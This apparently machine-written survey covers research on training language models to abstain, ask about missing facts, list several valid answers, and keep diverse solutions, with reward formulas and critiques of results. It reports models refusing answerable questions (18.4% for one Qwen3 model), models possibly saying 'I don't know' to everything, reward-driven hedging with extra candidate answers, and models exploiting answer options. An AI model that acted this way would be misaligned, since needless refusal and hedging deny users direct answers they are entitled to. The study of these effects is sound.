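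A model that notices the gap in the fifth of 20 sentences earns the full reward of 1 if it stops there and abstains. It earns 0.625 if it writes the other 15 sentences and then abstains, but only 0.125 if it writes them and then guesses. A model that never notices the gap and gives a wrong answer earns 0.5. The reward is therefore lowest for a response that recognises the gap and commits to an answer anyway.

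SURE cut the average reasoning on unanswerable questions from 1,261 tokens to 591, and on answerable ones from 1,055 to 689, so reasoning was no longer longer on the unanswerable questions. Recall rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points in the main results, although the gain given in the abstract is 14.7%. The plain reward hardly changed the length of the reasoning (1,170 tokens on unanswerable questions and 1,068 on answerable ones), but it did at least as well as SURE on recall in several comparisons. On the arithmetic questions, for instance, SURE reached a clearly higher recall for only one of the four models. SURE's advantages are shorter reasoning and the way the model treats answerable questions. They do not show that a model needs special supervision of its reasoning to abstain.

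"I don't know" is also a poor response to someone who forgot to mention a number, so *Ask, Condition or Abstain* uses graded rewards. All three models scored higher with these rewards than with rewards for "I don't know", but only by 2 to 8 points, and the benchmark uses the same scale as the reward. A model that abstained on every problem in the benchmark would score exactly 50, so Qwen3-8B's 51.7 is only slightly better than never answering. Its 91.5% on GSM8K is the evidence that it didn't learn to abstain on everything. During training, abstention appeared quickly, and asking and conditional answers increased more slowly. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, also reward more than refusal. Their verifier checks whether the model's clarification identifies the missing information, and the resulting 3-billion-parameter model handled unanswerable questions far better than the model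 it started from.

In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed one sentence containing a number from each arithmetic problem and used a language model to check that the problem could no longer be solved. This produced two test sets, GSM8K-Insufficient with 865 problems and MetaMath-Insufficient with 1,130. Training is a conversation. A model that says the information is insufficient receives the deleted sentence and can then solve the problem. A model that answers too soon is told that it is wrong and may try again, for up to four turns.

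The training method, GRIL, uses a reward on incomplete problems that weights noticing the gap at 0.3 and the final solution at 0.7. Each wasted turn halves the part for noticing. On a complete problem, a right answer receives the usual reward and an unnecessary request receives a penalty of 2. The table gives the share of GSM8K-Insufficient problems on which the model noticed the gap, with the share it eventually solved in brackets.

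| Model | Plain question | Warning in the prompt | Supervised training | GRIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.6% (1.8%) | 45.7% (21.0%) | 64.6% (31.6%) | 90.8% (61.6%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.0% (20.6%) | 81.5% (54.9%) | 90.3% (62.7%) | 88.0% (73.5%) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.2% (16.0%) | 79.2% (44.6%) | 82.4% (48.4%) | 84.6% (52.3%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.6% (41.3%) | 88.9% (66.7%) | 92.8% (63.6%) | 96.5% (72.8%) |

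Qiu and colleagues emphasise the jump from 4.6% to 90.8%, but their training prompt tells the model to write "insufficient information" when a fact is missing, so the models that only received a warning are the better comparison. For three of the four models, the warning alone accounts for most of the improvement in noticing missing facts. The smallest gain beyond the warning is 5.4 points, for Qwen3-0.6B. Only Qwen2.5-1.5B needed training to notice most of the missing facts.

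The reward for a final solution also matters. For Qwen2.5-3B, supervised training on example conversations produced slightly more detection than GRIL but fewer solved problems. Like Tsvilodub and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues did not train a model on only complete problems, so their experiment shows how to teach models to ask, but not whether ordinary RLVR makes them ask less.

### False alarms on solvable problems

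A model that abstains more may be doing so on all problems, including complete ones. Qiu and colleagues provide the clearest check, having tested their models on equal numbers of complete and incomplete problems. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRIL raised recall from 42% to 86% and precision from 95% to 96%, which implies that the false alarm rate on complete problems rose from about 2% to 3.5%. For Qwen2.5-3B, recall rose from 76% to 89%, and the false alarm rate fell from about 2.5% to 1.7%.

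The penalty for unnecessary requests probably explains much of this. Suppose that the base rewards for noticing a gap and for a correct solution are both 1, and that a model which answers too soon will ask on its next turn. The model loses 0.15 if it answers an incomplete problem too soon and 2 if it asks about a complete one, so asking straight away is worthwhile only if it is at least 93% sure that something is missing. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) also adds a penalty for wrongly calling a problem unsolvable, and tracks how often its models refuse across all problems.

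The results without such a penalty are less reassuring. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Qwen3-8B scored 88.0% on GSM8K when "I don't know" was rewarded, nearly 6 points below the run trained on correct answers only. The graded rewards reduced that loss to just over 2 points. In shorter runs with graded rewards, raising the share of missing-premise problems from 10% to 50% increased the benchmark score from 28.3 to 53.2 but lowered GSM8K accuracy from 92.5% to 82.1%.

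After training with SURE, one of Tsvilodub and colleagues' models, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, abstained on 18.4% of answerable questions. The rate was 33.3% with a method from *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), which uses a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to stop the reasoning when a question looks unanswerable. Even the lower rate would annoy users, who would get no direct answer to nearly one in five answerable questions. Tsvilodub and colleagues do not report the rate for the starting model, so it is unclear how much of the 18.4% was due to the training.

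A model can also have a legitimate reason to abstain on a solvable problem if it probably can't solve it. In Bottman and Oblomkov's arithmetic experiment, a model trained with a penalty slightly above the break-even level abstained on 11% of the problems it had often failed before training, and on 1% of the others. If the SUM-trained models do the same, some of their lost accuracy comes from abstaining on problems they were unlikely to get right. The accuracy scores can't show whether this happened, because they count an abstention on a solvable problem as an error.

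### Unfamiliar defects and other subjects

A model trained on edited problems could learn to recognize the typical marks of an edit without getting better at judging whether a question has an answer. A comparison of training data in *Ask, Condition or Abstain* suggests that this risk is real. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on equal amounts of data from three sources and tested it on the Missing-Premise Benchmark. Training on correct answers alone had given a score of 8.7. Data in the style of Treecut, a program that makes a problem unanswerable by removing one link between its quantities, gave 15.4. SUM problems, which have five kinds of defect, gave 47.4, close to the 51.7 from the researchers' own data.

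So the model learned little about other defects from training on one narrow kind, but training on several kinds carried over well. But the categories in SUM and the Missing-Premise Benchmark both draw on the earlier work that produced UMWP, so the three sets resemble one another more than they resemble real users' questions. High scores on UMWP after training on SUM therefore don't show how a model would handle a kind of defect that these sets don't include.

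Qiu and colleagues also tested their arithmetic-trained models on other subjects by deleting facts from HotpotQA, whose questions require information from several sources, and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The models detected more of the gaps and solved more of the problems in both, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's success on CommonsenseQA rose by more than 18 points. The researchers removed the facts in the same way as in training, so these tests covered new subjects but not a new kind of defect.

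The rise on SelfAware, up to 99% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, looks like the strongest evidence that abstention spreads beyond mathematics. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models reason about the limits of their own knowledge, but they tested no answerable factual questions. A model that wrote "I don't know" in response to everything outside mathematics would also score 99%, and nothing in the training discouraged that, since all the solvable problems were mathematical. A few hundred ordinary questions, such as asking for the capital of a country, would have shown whether the models were doing this.

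The subjective questions in AbstentionBench come closest to an open-ended request. Tsvilodub and colleagues report the results for these and for questions with false premises together. With the plain reward, recall rose by 27 points, but accuracy on the answerable questions from the same datasets fell from 64% to 56%. With SURE, recall rose by 15 points and accuracy stayed at about 66%. The models had trained on other questions from the same benchmark, so even this did not test them on unfamiliar material.

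Qiu and colleagues point out that in many open-ended tasks the missing premises are the user's goals and trade-offs, which have no single correct value. Training on problems with deleted sentences gives a model no practice with gaps of that kind.

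## Questions with one valid answer and questions with several

To test how a model handles a sound request with several good responses, researchers need questions with more than one valid answer rather than missing-premise problems. They can still mark the responses automatically if they know every valid answer.

*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) uses the example of a film database and the request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers. The database queries for these two readings differ by one pair of brackets, but the second also returns all other horror films, whatever their budget. If the user adds that the budget applies only to thrillers, only one query is right, and a program can check the answer. The ambiguous request and its clarified version therefore form a pair with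 the same database and nearly the same wording.

Let $A$ be the set of valid answers, $P$ the set of answers in the response, and $m$ the number of valid answers that the response includes. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{m}{|A|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{m}{|P|}.$$

Full coverage is the share of requests for which the response includes every valid answer. A response with only one of the two film queries has a recall of 1/2 and a precision of 1, and doesn't count towards full coverage. A response with both queries has a recall and precision of 1, and adding a third, wrong query lowers its precision to 2/3. On the clarified request, where only one query is valid, a response with both has a precision of 1/2. Low recall on the ambiguous version can therefore indicate commitment, and low precision on the clarified version can indicate needless hedging. Neither measure is a commitment rate,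 though, because a response that lists several wrong answers also has low recall.

### Habit or inability

A model that gives one answer may have missed the others, or it may have found them and left them out. To separate these explanations, an experiment could compare how models do on the same problems under two prompts, as Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) did in *FLOWEDIT*. One prompt asked only for a solution. The other said that the problem contained conflicting or ambiguous conditions and asked for every valid interpretation with its answer. As with the reminders to abstain, a higher score under the second prompt would suggest that models can find the other answers but don't usually give them.

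Their 5,000 problems each have between one and four accepted answers. In one, a company is pouring a warehouse foundation 20 metres long and 0.6 metres deep, with concrete at $300 per cubic metre. The plans set the width at 12 metres, but building codes require at least 15. The concrete costs $43,200 if the company follows the plans and $54,000 if it follows the codes. The table shows how often each model gave all the accepted answers and no others.

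| Model | No hint | Told of several interpretations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 3% | 4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24% | 25% |

The differences of 0 to 4 points suggest inability rather than habit, but the averages combine changes in opposite directions. With the hint, GPT-5's score on pure mathematics problems with four answers rose from 24% to 43%, while its score on well-posed everyday problems fell from 27% to 17%. Some of these groups are very small. Every score for three-answer problems in pure mathematics is a multiple of one ninth, which suggests that there were only nine such problems.

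The scores on well-posed problems are also hard to believe. The problems range from middle-school to early-college level, and GPT-5 should solve far more than a quarter of them. Stranger still, Qwen3-4B-Base received credit for all four answers on 54–61% of the four-answer problems without any hint, but for the single answer on only 14–19% of the well-posed ones. Errors in the answer key or in answer matching may explain this. The prompt without the hint also has only one field for the final answer, which itself encourages a single answer. On the foundation problem, a model scores zero if it says the legal minimum takes precedence and answers $54,000, although this is a defensible recommendation.

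Tang and colleagues then trained two of the models on problems with complete sets of answers. This was supervised training, so it can't show what RLVR does. With the hint, Qwen3-4B-Base's score rose from 25% to 47%. On four-answer problems, the trained model's scores were identical to the untrained model's in all three subject areas, although Tang and colleagues write that the gains grow with the number of answers.

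### Rewards for more than one answer

Saparina and Lapata used reinforcement learning to teach a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to list the readings of a request. The reward was recall on ambiguous requests and precision on clear ones. They trained the model separately on Abg-CoQA, which contains conversational questions about a passage, and Ambrosia, which contains database requests, for which a program can run each query and compare the results. Ambrosia's test set has 131 ambiguous requests, with an average of 2.3 valid answers each, and 309 clear ones. The ratio of clear to ambiguous requests is close to that average, which suggests that most of the clear requests are clarified versions of the ambiguous ones. That would make the dataset very close to a set of matched pairs.

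| | Abg-CoQA: before | Supervised | Reinforcement | Ambrosia: before | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ambiguous requests* | | | | | | |
| Recall | 62.3% | 48.1% | 78.1% | 22.5% | 68.5% | 82.4% |
| Precision | 42.7% | 70.3% | 53.5% | 30.8% | 75.6% | 77.5% |
| Full coverage | 45.5% | 20.3% | 61.0% | 3.8% | 58.8% | 74.1% |
| *Clear requests* | | | | | | |
| Recall | 77.7% | 77.6% | 90.9% | 22.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
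| Precision | 40.6% | 70.6% | 40.7% | 18.8% | 74.7% | 74.7% |

The rise in full coverage on Ambrosia, from 3.8% to 74.1%, seems to come mostly from better query writing rather than from less tendency to commit to one interpretation. The starting model's prompt already asked it to look for several interpretations, but it produced the right query for only 22% of the clear requests. As a rough check, if a model wrote each query independently and as accurately as it does on clear requests, full coverage with 2.3 valid answers per request would be about $0.22^{2.3} \approx 3\%$ before training and $0.887^{2.3} \approx 76\%$ after it, close to the measured figures.

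A much larger Qwen3 model (235 billion parameters, no extra training) gives better evidence of a separate failure to list readings. It included the right query for 74.1% of the clear requests, so the same calculation predicts full coverage of about 50% on the ambiguous ones. It reached 18.3%, even though it was prompted to look for ambiguity. It also added unnecessary queries to clear requests, where its precision was only 57.8%. This model seems to have trouble telling which requests are ambiguous, rather than just tending to give one answer.

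Supervised training, without any reinforcement learning, reduced full coverage on Abg-CoQA from 45.5% to 20.3%. Saparina and Lapata describe the model as having learned to commit to a single answer.

After reinforcement learning, the model had the opposite problem. A recall of 90.9% and a precision of 40.7% on clear questions suggest that it typically gave two or more answers where only one was right. The training mix probably contributed. Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous examples until they made up three quarters of the training data. Consider a model that knows two candidate answers but can't tell whether both are valid. Let $q$ be the probability that both are, and suppose that the model's first choice is always valid. Listing both earns

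$$q + \frac{1-q}{2},$$

and giving one earns

$$\frac{q}{2} + (1-q).$$

Listing both answers is better when $q$ is above 1/2. At the training share of 0.75, listing both earns 0.875 and giving one earns 0.625. In the Abg-CoQA test set, however, only 12% of questions are ambiguous. The training mix can't be the whole explanation, since training on Ambrosia used the same proportions and precision on clear requests rose to 74.7%. Ambrosia has only three types of ambiguity, which may be easier to recognise, and running a query is a more reliable check than the word overlap used as the reward for Abg-CoQA. Saparina and Lapata argue that where safety matters, giving extra interpretations is better than silently committing to one. Their argument is reasonable for requests with serious consequences, but less so for simple questions about a passage.

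*A²SEARCH* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) kept existing factual questions and added valid answers missing from their answer keys. One question is where the husband of Hayranidil Kadın died. The key lists Constantinople, but the Çırağan Palace, which is in Constantinople, is also correct. A verifier using the original key would reject the palace, so ordinary RLVR can penalise a correct answer as well as reward a model for committing to a single answer.

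To find more such cases, Zhang and colleagues had five models that search Wikipedia make about 4 million attempts at 49,938 questions. Four proprietary models then judged whether the evidence in an attempt supported its answer. The researchers kept an alternative answer if at least three of the four accepted it. People who checked a sample of 100 agreed with 96%. About 19% of the questions gained at least one extra answer.

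They used GRPO with a reward based on the answer-level F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}, \qquad r = 1 - 0.4\,(1-F).$$

The second formula applies when at least one answer is right. A response in the right format with no right answer earns 0.1, and one in the wrong format earns 0. If a question has two valid answers, giving one earns about 0.87 and giving both earns 1, whereas the ordinary reward does not increase for the second answer.

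The resulting 7-billion-parameter model averaged an F1 of 48.4% on four benchmarks whose questions require several steps of search, compared with 46.2% for the larger ReSearch-32B. Those two models differ in training data and much else, so a better comparison is with a 7-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues trained on the same questions with only the original answer in each key. That model scored 44.4%, so accepting several answers appears to have raised the score by 4 points. The two runs also used different prompts, which may account for some of the gap.

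These four benchmarks still accept only one answer per question, so a second valid answer lowers the score. The model's advantage there may come partly from hedging between candidates when it is unsure. Suppose that one answer is right, and that the model's best candidate has a probability $p_1$ of being that answer and the next best a probability $p_2$. One candidate earns $0.1 + 0.9\,p_1$ on average, and two earn about $0.1 + 0.767\,(p_1 + p_2)$. Listing both is better when

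$$p_2 > 0.17\,p_1.$$

If the best candidate has a 50% chance of being right, a second one with a 9% chance is worth adding, so the reward can produce longer lists without teaching the model to recognise ambiguity. The reward doesn't distinguish between two right answers and two answers the model is uncertain between, and a user would need to know which they were given.

AmbigQA is a better test because people wrote down the valid answers to its ambiguous questions. On this benchmark, the model with several accepted answers had a recall of 43.2% and an F1 of 48.1%, compared with 38.4% and 44.6% for the single-answer version. The several-answer model averaged 1.51 answers per question across all the benchmarks, so it did not list alternatives indiscriminately. The paired comparison would need separate commitment rates for ambiguous and clear questions, which Zhang and colleagues did not publish.

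### Sets of diagnoses

A doctor who sees a patient with a cough and a fever usually considers several conditions before ordering tests. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on cases like this from DDXPlus, a dataset that gives each patient's symptoms and a list of plausible diagnoses. Ordinary RLVR leaves room for only one answer, whereas their multi-answer reward counts the correct ones in a set of $K$:

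$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i \in Y^*].$$

Here $Y^*$ is the set of valid answers, and the bracket equals 1 if answer $a_i$ belongs to it and 0 if it doesn't. The prompt requires exactly $K$ different answers, and the whole reward is zero if any answer is repeated.

In one case, a 61-year-old man is coughing up blood and has chest pain and a fever. The answer key lists nine plausible conditions. The model trained to give three answers gave pulmonary embolism, pneumonia and tuberculosis. It would score 2, because the last two are on the list. The model trained to give one answer answered tuberculosis, though its reasoning also discussed pneumonia and lung cancer, which are both on the list. This is only one patient, but it shows how a model can consider alternatives and then leave them out of its answer.

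The main comparison used sets of three diagnoses. Puri and colleagues prompted the untrained model and both trained models for three diagnoses. They also sampled three separate responses from the model trained to give one answer.

| Model and request | Correct-answer score | First answer right | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, asked for three | 0.31 | 24% | 1,131 |
| Trained for one, sampled three times | 0.62 | 50% | 1,191 |
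| Trained for one, asked for three | 0.67 | 42% | 695 |
| Trained for three, asked for three | 0.79 | 42% | 677 |

For the sampled responses, "first answer right" refers to one response chosen at random.

Models trained to give a single answer could still list several when asked. When asked for three diagnoses, the model trained to give one scored more than twice as high as the untrained model. Some of that gain probably came from learning the dataset's names for diseases, because the check requires an exact match. On the study's other two tasks, trivia questions with missing evidence and short programs, the model trained to give one answer also scored slightly above the untrained model when asked for several. If RLVR makes a model offer fewer alternatives, these results suggest that it changes the model's default behavior rather than reducing its ability to list them.

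Prompts that fix the number of answers don't show whether a model's habit of committing to one answer has changed. A model that must give three diagnoses doesn't have to decide whether a patient's symptoms support only one. A test of this habit would let the model choose how many diagnoses to give, then compare its responses to cases with one plausible diagnosis and cases with several.

Puri and colleagues also trained versions for sets of two to five diagnoses and evaluated them on 5,000 cases. They report the results as "coverage", which they use to mean both the number of correct answers in a set and the share of answers that are correct. These figures only make sense as shares, because the paper also reports that the number of correct diagnoses rises with set size. The last column is the share multiplied by the set size.

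| Diagnoses per set | Share correct | Implied number correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 2.04 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 2.60 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 3.10 |

On this reading, each additional diagnosis is right about half the time. Larger sets include more of the plausible conditions, but also more that the key doesn't support. The score of 0.79 in the main comparison must be on a different scale, because the matching figure here is 0.68. It also seems unlikely that 79% of all the diagnoses are right when the first one, which the model treats as the most likely, is right only 42% of the time. It is therefore safer to use the main comparison to rank the four methods than to measure how complete the lists are.

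A list can still overstate what the model knows. Puri and colleagues trained another version to attach a confidence $q_i$ to each answer, and subtracted a penalty for the average squared error:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(q_i - \mathbf{1}[a_i \in Y^*]\right)^2.$$

On the medical cases, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy for the first diagnosis from 0.16 to 0.01. It worked less well on the trivia questions, where less than 30% of the sets contained the right answer. The model still tended to make its confidences add up to 1, as if the right answer had to be on its list. A model that offers alternatives avoids committing to one answer, but a user could still be wrongly certain that one of them is right.

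### The same solution in every sample

Researchers use "loss of diversity" for two different changes. One is commitment, where a single response ignores the alternatives. The other is when a model gives the same answer each time someone repeats the request. A team has to measure them separately because either can occur without the other. In the film example, a model that always returns both queries and explains the difference never commits, although its samples are identical. If a model instead returns each query half the time and never mentions that there is a choice, it commits every time, even though its answers vary as much as they can.

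Wu and colleagues found that answer entropy fell after RLVR, which means that answers varied less across samples. Puri and colleagues also measured variety across samples, by collecting 30 diagnoses per patient, either as 30 single answers or as ten sets of three. The model trained to give one answer produced about four different diagnoses per patient on average, and the model trained to give three produced about eight.

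d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, studied whether one way of solving a problem crowds out the others. Their benchmark, ModeBench, has five types of task, including graph colouring, short Python programs and meal planning with a limited set of ingredients. Its verifier checks whether a solution is correct and identifies which solution it is, so rewording an answer doesn't count as variety. If $q_c$ is the share of correct responses that use solution $c$, the diversity score is

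$$D = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2.$$

This score is the chance that two correct responses use different solutions. It is 0 if every correct response is the same, 0.5 for an even split between two solutions, and about 0.22 if seven out of eight correct responses use one solution and the eighth uses another. Because the score covers only correct responses, a model can't raise it just by solving more problems.

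d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with three RLVR methods on each type of task, five times each. The diversity score fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The change was greatest for Python. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way, but after training with one of the methods, it did so for as few as 22.

The reward itself doesn't favour one correct solution over another. The concentration comes from a feedback loop, because the solution that the model samples more often also receives more reinforcement. In a simple model with a separate adjustable score for each solution, let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities of two correct solutions and $P$ the total probability of a correct response. A small training step with step size $\eta$ changes the balance between the two by

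$$\Delta \ln\frac{p_A}{p_B} \approx \eta\,(1-P)\,(p_A-p_B).$$

If the model starts with a 30% chance of giving solution A and a 10% chance of giving solution B, training widens the gap, even though both solutions earn the same reward. This effect fades once nearly every response is correct, but by then the model may hardly ever give B.

Current commercial models are even more repetitive. Seven of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, solved 99.1% of the problems at the three easiest levels, with an average diversity score of 0.232. The most diverse model with fewer than 2 billion parameters scored 0.570 but solved only 27.3%. On 128 graph-colouring problems, all of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses were correct, but eight responses to the same problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. Even 512 attempts at each Python problem found less than 2% of the known solutions. Without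 these models' earlier checkpoints, it is unclear how much of the repetition RLVR caused.

These results are not evidence of unwanted commitment, because one valid colouring fully answers a graph-colouring problem. Varied sampling also doesn't reliably make up for a response that ignores other readings of a request. Saparina and Lapata found that sampling a model repeatedly did not recover all the interpretations of an ambiguous request.

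Automatic checking doesn't have to lead to this repetition. d'Aliberti and colleagues saved one correct example of each solution that a model found during training, and trained the model on the saved examples equally often. For a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, their main version of this method raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by 90% relative to an ordinary training run, and nearly doubled the effective number of different solutions. They then took eight answers from each model and removed an option from the task, such as a colour or an ingredient. Models trained with the saved examples were more likely to have at least one answer that still worked. A user who can't follow the first suggestion would have to ask for another response to benefit from this variety, because the method doesn't train a model to offer alternatives within a single response.

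## The same question with and without answer options

A few text rules can turn thousands of multiple-choice questions into partial pairs by removing the options. Most of the shortened questions still have one right answer, so the pairs mainly test how much a model depends on the options. Some of the studies also include questions for which no definite answer is right, and these come closer to testing whether a model commits to an answer when it shouldn't.

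### How much the options help

In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested 25 models on questions from 15 benchmarks. For benchmarks that already had answer options, they removed the options and dropped questions that mention them ("which of the following") or stop mid-sentence. This left 7,130 of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro. For benchmarks without options, such as the GSM8K arithmetic problems, they mostly used option lists that other researchers had built from the wrong answers of 60 open models. The models saw the options before reasoning, after reasoning, or not at all.

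All models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 20 to 30 percentage points higher when they saw the options first than when they saw none, and the gap was larger still for reasoning models. Lucky guesses explain part of it. A model that can answer a fraction $f$ of the questions unaided, and guesses among four options on the rest, would score

$$f + \frac{1-f}{4} = 0.25 + 0.75f,$$

so 60% without options becomes 70% with them. Reasoning models tended to beat even this allowance, most of them by a wider margin than any ordinary model.

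Working out an answer and then picking the nearest option explained only about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right with options and wrong without them. For the rest, Raman and colleagues suspect that the models eliminated options or used cues in their wording. Options can also help legitimately, for example by showing how precise a number should be. The study's free-text grading was strict about precision, requiring a numerical answer to be right to as many digits as the model gave.

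One experiment tested whether options shape the reasoning itself by having models reason to a free answer before seeing the options and choosing one. A question counted as solved if either answer was right. The three largest non-reasoning models still scored higher when they had the options from the start. Qwen3 models with their reasoning switched off for the second step did too, by a wider margin. However, the second step added less than it should have, because some models failed to match their own answer to the list. After a correct free answer, Qwen2.5-72B chose a wrong option 40% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B did so 67.5% of the time, close to the 75% expected from random guessing among four options.

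The later version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* (ICML 2026) covers 27 models and adds that harder wrong options do not reliably remove the problem. Neither version isolates the effect of RLVR, because the reasoning models differ from the ordinary ones in size, family and training data. Three of the reasoning models are also R1 Distill models, which were not themselves trained with RLVR.

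The size of the gap also depends on which questions can be asked without options. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check which questions still made sense without them. Only 48.9% of a sample from MMLU-Pro passed, as did 44.1% of MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. On the MMLU-Pro questions that passed, GPT-5 mini's score fell only from 87.3% to 85.9% when the options were removed, and GPT-4.1's from 81.0% to 78.7%, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell by nearly 10 points.

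They also ran the reverse test, adding five plausible wrong answers to each SimpleQA question. GPT-4.1 rose from 44% to 68%, although guessing would have raised it only to about 53%. So the options seem to help these stronger models more with facts than with problems they can reason through, since a model may well recognise a name or date that it can't recall.

### Clinical cases

*The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* (Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues, 2026) also found fairly small gaps. The two models were given 162 clinical cases from MMLU-Pro, once with up to ten options and once as free-text requests for a diagnosis. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 140 cases with options (86.4%) and 131 without (80.9%). Gemini 3 Pro was right on 147 with options (90.7%) and 144 without (88.9%). Neither difference was significant by McNemar's test ($p = 0.07$ for R1 and $p = 0.65$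 for Gemini).

For R1, this was a close call. It missed 17 cases in both forms, which implies that 14 cases went from right to wrong when the options disappeared and 5 went the other way. The plain formula for the test gives

$$\frac{(14-5)^2}{14+5} \approx 4.26,$$

which is above the usual threshold of 3.84. The published value of 3.37 matches a more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. With 162 cases, the true loss could be anything from almost nothing to about 11 points. The result therefore doesn't show that R1 does equally well without options, though it makes a loss of 20 to 30 points on questions like these very unlikely.

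Bajwa and colleagues judged 17 of Gemini's 18 free-text errors to be clinically reasonable answers that differed from the key. Counting those as correct would raise its free-text score to 161 of 162, well above its score with options. But they didn't classify its multiple-choice errors in the same way, so the adjusted score can't be compared with the multiple-choice one. Still, removing the options evidently left some questions with several defensible answers instead of one, which makes them more like real requests for advice.

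The prompts make it impossible to measure how readily a model commits to one answer. When the question had options, the model had to select the most likely one. Without options, it had to give a diagnosis and a differential diagnosis, a list of other conditions that could explain the symptoms. Any model that followed this second instruction offered alternatives, whatever its habits. Both models also answered through Perplexity, a search service, and cited literature, so some answers may rest on retrieved text.

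### Questions without a right option

Researchers can replace the right option with "None of the above", which makes every specific option wrong. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a photograph shows a forest, and the options are a shopping mall, a street, a home and "None of the above". Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images as well as text, identified the forest in its reasoning but rejected "None of the above" because the setting was identifiable, and answered "home".

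On MMLU-Pro, the same replacement lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 81.0% to 54.6%. Lack of knowledge can't explain most of that drop, because the model scored 78.7% with no options. If these scores cover the same questions, GPT-4.1 answered at least 24 in every 100 correctly without options but got them wrong when it had to reject the listed answers. Wilcox and colleagues used a similar replacement in their Arctic questions, but they had no free-text version, so they couldn't separate commitment from lack of knowledge this way.

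Raman and colleagues added the option "No other option is correct" to every question in one of their tests, and made it the right answer to some of them. The reasoning model, the 70-billion-parameter R1 Distill, chose it on 58% of the questions where it was right and 6% of the others. Llama 3 70B Instruct, an ordinary model, chose it on 46% and 10%, respectively. This suggests that the reasoning model was less inclined to settle for a wrong option, though it may just have solved more of the questions, which makes it easier to see that none of the other options is right.

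Some questions have no definite answer in any format. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) uses 360 of them and their answerable counterparts from BBQ, a benchmark of short scenes about two people. In one scene, a boy and a girl stay behind after a mathematics class to talk to the teacher, and the question is who is bad at maths. Half of the items give too little information to answer the question, so the right response is that nobody can tell. The other half add detail that supplies the answer, such as that the boy is afraid of failing.

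Three instruction-following models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each item in three formats. In the first, they chose between the two people and "unknown". In the second, they rated their agreement with a statement such as "The boy is bad at math". In the third, they answered in free text, and a fourth model sorted the answers into the three options from the first format. The table covers only the unsettled items. The bias score runs from −100 (always against the stereotype) to +100 (always with it), and "unknown" counts as zero.

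| Model | Named a person, with options | Named a person, free text | Bias, with options | Bias, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36.5% | 2.5% | +16.4 | +1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.9% | 19.2% | +15.7 | +7.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21.0% | 33.7% | +10.8 | +9.2 |

Mistral and Llama named a person much less often in free text than with answer options, whereas Gemma did so more often. Mistral went from the most biased of the three models with options to the least biased in free text, mainly because it seldom named anyone. Dividing its bias score by the share of responses that named a person gives about 45 with options and 56 in free text, so when it did name someone, its preference for the stereotyped person was no weaker in free text.

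A model that rarely commits to an answer in free text may not be showing good judgement, since it may also hedge when there is a clear answer. Merzlyakova and colleagues report the total number of free-text responses that the sorting model classed as "unknown". Subtracting those on unsettled items shows that this label went to about 28% of Mistral's responses on items that did have an answer, 18% of Llama's and 8% of Gemma's. Some of these are sorting errors, but Mistral seems to have hedged fairly often even when the scene contained the answer.

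Other details of the prompt mattered as much as the presence of options. Mistral correctly chose "unknown" on 82.9% of unsettled items when it was first on the list, compared with 51.9% in the least favourable order. Asking Gemma to explain its reasoning raised its correct free-text responses from 54.9% to 77.7%. The multiple-choice prompt included an instruction not to explain, so the fairer comparison for Gemma is 21% commitment with options against 45% in free text without a request to explain.

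Ratings are harder to interpret. The models chose a middle rating on only 22% to 43% of the unsettled items, but a model that strongly disagreed with "The boy is bad at math" could have been rejecting the question as unanswerable. The study also included 158 opinion-survey questions with no right answer. How the models ranked on matching the public's responses to these questions again depended on the format.

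### Two training studies with opposite results

Both training studies here rewarded models for answering multiple-choice questions correctly. One study found that this training worsened answers to questions without options, while the other found that it improved open-ended responses.

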